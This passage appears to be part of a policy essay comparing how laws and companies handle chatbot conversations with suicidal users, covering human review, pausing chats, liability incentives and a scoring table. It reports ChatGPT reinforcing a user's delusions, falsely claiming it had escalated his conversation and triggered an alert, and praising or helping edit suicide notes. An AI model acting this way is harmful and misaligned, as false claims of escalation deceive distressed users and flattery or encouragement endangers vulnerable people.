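Human review is now the weakest part of the system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must read through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If California had passed the PAUSE Act in its final form, suspended conversations would have had to wait for a team like this one, and OpenAI would have needed to hire many more reviewers or leave people cut off for days.

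Allan Brooks's case shows how badly a user can be misled about review. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

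When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely claimed that it would escalate the conversation for review and, when he doubted this, that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. Adler told Fortune (2025) that "the human safety nets really seem not to have worked as intended."

Brooks was in much the same position as the man in Case B, and he was asking for help. A provider that offers review should make sure its chatbot can pass a request to a person and never falsely claims to have done so. Such a claim is worse than offering no help, because the user may stop looking for another way to reach a person.

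OpenAI lets users appeal, but the dispute in *Doe v. OpenAI* showed that an appeal achieves little when the company gives a vague reason, reviews the case itself, and reverses its decision within a day. Under OpenAI's published list of factors, a user can dispute only whether he broke a rule.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic has more clearly favoured continuing the conversation. In August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, but instructed them not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Even in ordinary use, ending a chat is a mild measure because the user can start a new one straight away.

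The instruction governs only the model's behavior, so it doesn't address what the company may do with an account. It also depends on the model detecting that a user is at risk. Otherwise, the model might end a chat with someone whose abusive messages are a symptom of a crisis. Still, the Claude models that Nepal and colleagues tested behaved much as the instruction directs, and kept asking about the user's safety after the user had refused outside help.

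Staying in the conversation helps a user only if the chatbot responds well. It would do most of what the woman in Case A needs by continuing to ask whether she was safe and what put her off calling someone, but telling her that it was all the support she needed would keep her from getting help elsewhere.

### Whether to pause or keep talking

The PAUSE Act's opening findings describe a suicidal crisis as a moment of acute distress and narrowed thinking that often passes. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues that human help can reduce the danger within minutes. People who favour a pause therefore argue that a chatbot that keeps replying holds the user's attention when it should be elsewhere, and that an endlessly patient listener makes it easier to put off telling a person.

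The strongest evidence for a pause comes from very long conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the case of a 23-year-old man in Texas who died in July 2025 after a four-hour exchange with ChatGPT. According to his family's lawyers, ChatGPT called him a hero and praised his suicide note. That August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If a chatbot becomes more dangerous the longer a crisis lasts, almost any interruption is better than letting the conversation continue.

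Those who think the chatbot should keep talking reply that cutting off the conversation can also harm the user. According to Techdirt's account of an article by law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, blunt referrals and abrupt endings can make people feel ashamed or hopeless. Suicide prevention courses teach people to build trust before they suggest help. Many users already know the crisis line exists and have come to the chatbot because they want something else. About half of the people who die by suicide denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or months, so a place where people will admit it is valuable.

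Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company follows expert guidance but that experts are unsure how best to handle these crises. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that the journalist Laura Reiley rejected this answer in October 2026. Before Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died in February 2025, she had discussed her worsening suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, which helped her edit her suicide note. Reiley had earlier written in a *New York Times* essay that the chatbot gave Sophie some sensible advice but also made it easier for her to hide how ill she was from people who could have acted.

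Reiley's objection is serious for both sides. When a chatbot keeps talking, a user can confide in it and tell no one else. But the PAUSE Act might not have ended the secrecy, because it required a moderator to read the chat but not to contact anyone. Sophie might have seen a crisis-line number she already knew and closed the window.

Both sides want a person to become involved, but they disagree about what the chatbot should do until that happens. The answer should depend mainly on what the chatbot is saying. In the Texas case, if the lawyers' account is accurate, the replies were dangerous and the provider should have stopped them within minutes. When the replies are safe and the chatbot is steadily encouraging the user to tell someone, stopping it removes a source of help without replacing it. Current laws do little to distinguish these cases. The PAUSE Act applies based on what the user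 types, although a company can check the chatbot's words more easily and correct them with less intrusion.

That would also make detection more useful. A provider could use a second model to check the chatbot's replies in any conversation about suicide, and switch to a stricter model or a fixed crisis message when the replies go wrong. This would not require the user to prove her state of mind or the provider to guess it.

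### Whether lawsuits make companies cut people off

Techdirt and the two writers it draws on argue that legal liability gives companies the wrong incentive. A company cannot predict which conversation about suicide will precede a death, so the legally safest course is to have none. They propose shielding companies from liability if they carefully try to help. Their model is Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what users post. Before that law, a court ruling left a website that moderated its users' posts more exposed to liability than one that did nothing. They also warn that when social media companies hid discussions of suicide, people moved them to places with less oversight.

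An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive could lead to more deaths. Suppose that of 100,000 users in distress, 10 will die if the chatbot keeps talking to them and 12 will die if the company cuts them off. Families can win $5 million for each death that follows a chat, but nothing for a death that follows a cut-off. The company would then pay $50 million if the chatbot keeps talking and nothing if it cuts users off, which gives it a strong reason to choose the policy under which two more people die.

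The same example also shows a problem with complete immunity from liability. A company that pays nothing in either case has no financial reason to find out which policy is safer. If it had to pay in both, continuing to talk with users would cost it $50 million and cutting them off would cost $60 million, so the safer policy would also be the cheaper one. But a company should not have to pay for deaths it could not have prevented. The law could instead hold it liable for carelessness, whether that means letting a chatbot encourage suicide or cutting off a user in crisis without offering help, and protect it if it followed a sound published procedure.

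Another weakness of the comparison with Section 230 is that the law protects websites from liability for other people's words, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. One reader commenting on the Techdirt article objected that shops would quickly withdraw any physical product that sometimes talked people into suicide.

Chatbots have not yet clearly behaved as one would expect from the liability argument. By September 2026, SB 243 had been in force for months and families had filed many lawsuits, yet all the models that Nepal and colleagues tested continued the conversation. Consumer apps with extra safety layers may be more cautious. SB 243 itself requires a protocol and a referral, but it does not require anyone to end a conversation.

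Much of what the public knows about how ChatGPT talks to suicidal people comes from transcripts that bereaved families found and lawyers quoted in lawsuits. Reiley has asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died, which would be a better source than complaints written to win a case. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians. Until companies open such records, with families' consent, shielding the companies from lawsuits would leave outsiders knowing even less about which policy saves lives.

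### How the regimes compare

The table scores written rules and stated practices, not how well companies carry them out. "Yes" means a regime largely meets the standards argued for earlier, "partly" means it meets some of them, and "no" means it does not meet them. A dash means the regime does not restrict the user in a way that calls for the safeguard. The dashes for SB 243 and New York's law therefore don't count much in their favor, because these laws avoid wrongful restrictions by requiring hardly any restrictions at all.

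Some of the scores are judgement calls. Adam's Law gets "yes" for its grounds only because it concerns children. It gets "partly" for appeal because a parent can change the limits, although a child cannot contest them. OpenAI gets "partly" for reasons because its notice in the *Doe* case named only a category of violation.

| Regime | Grounds | Measure | Human review | Reasons | Time limit | Appeal |
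|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSE Act, first draft | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| PAUSE Act, as amended | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| SB 243 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| New York's companion law | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Adam's Law | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| China's draft rules | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's policy and practice | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
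| Anthropic's instruction to Claude | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
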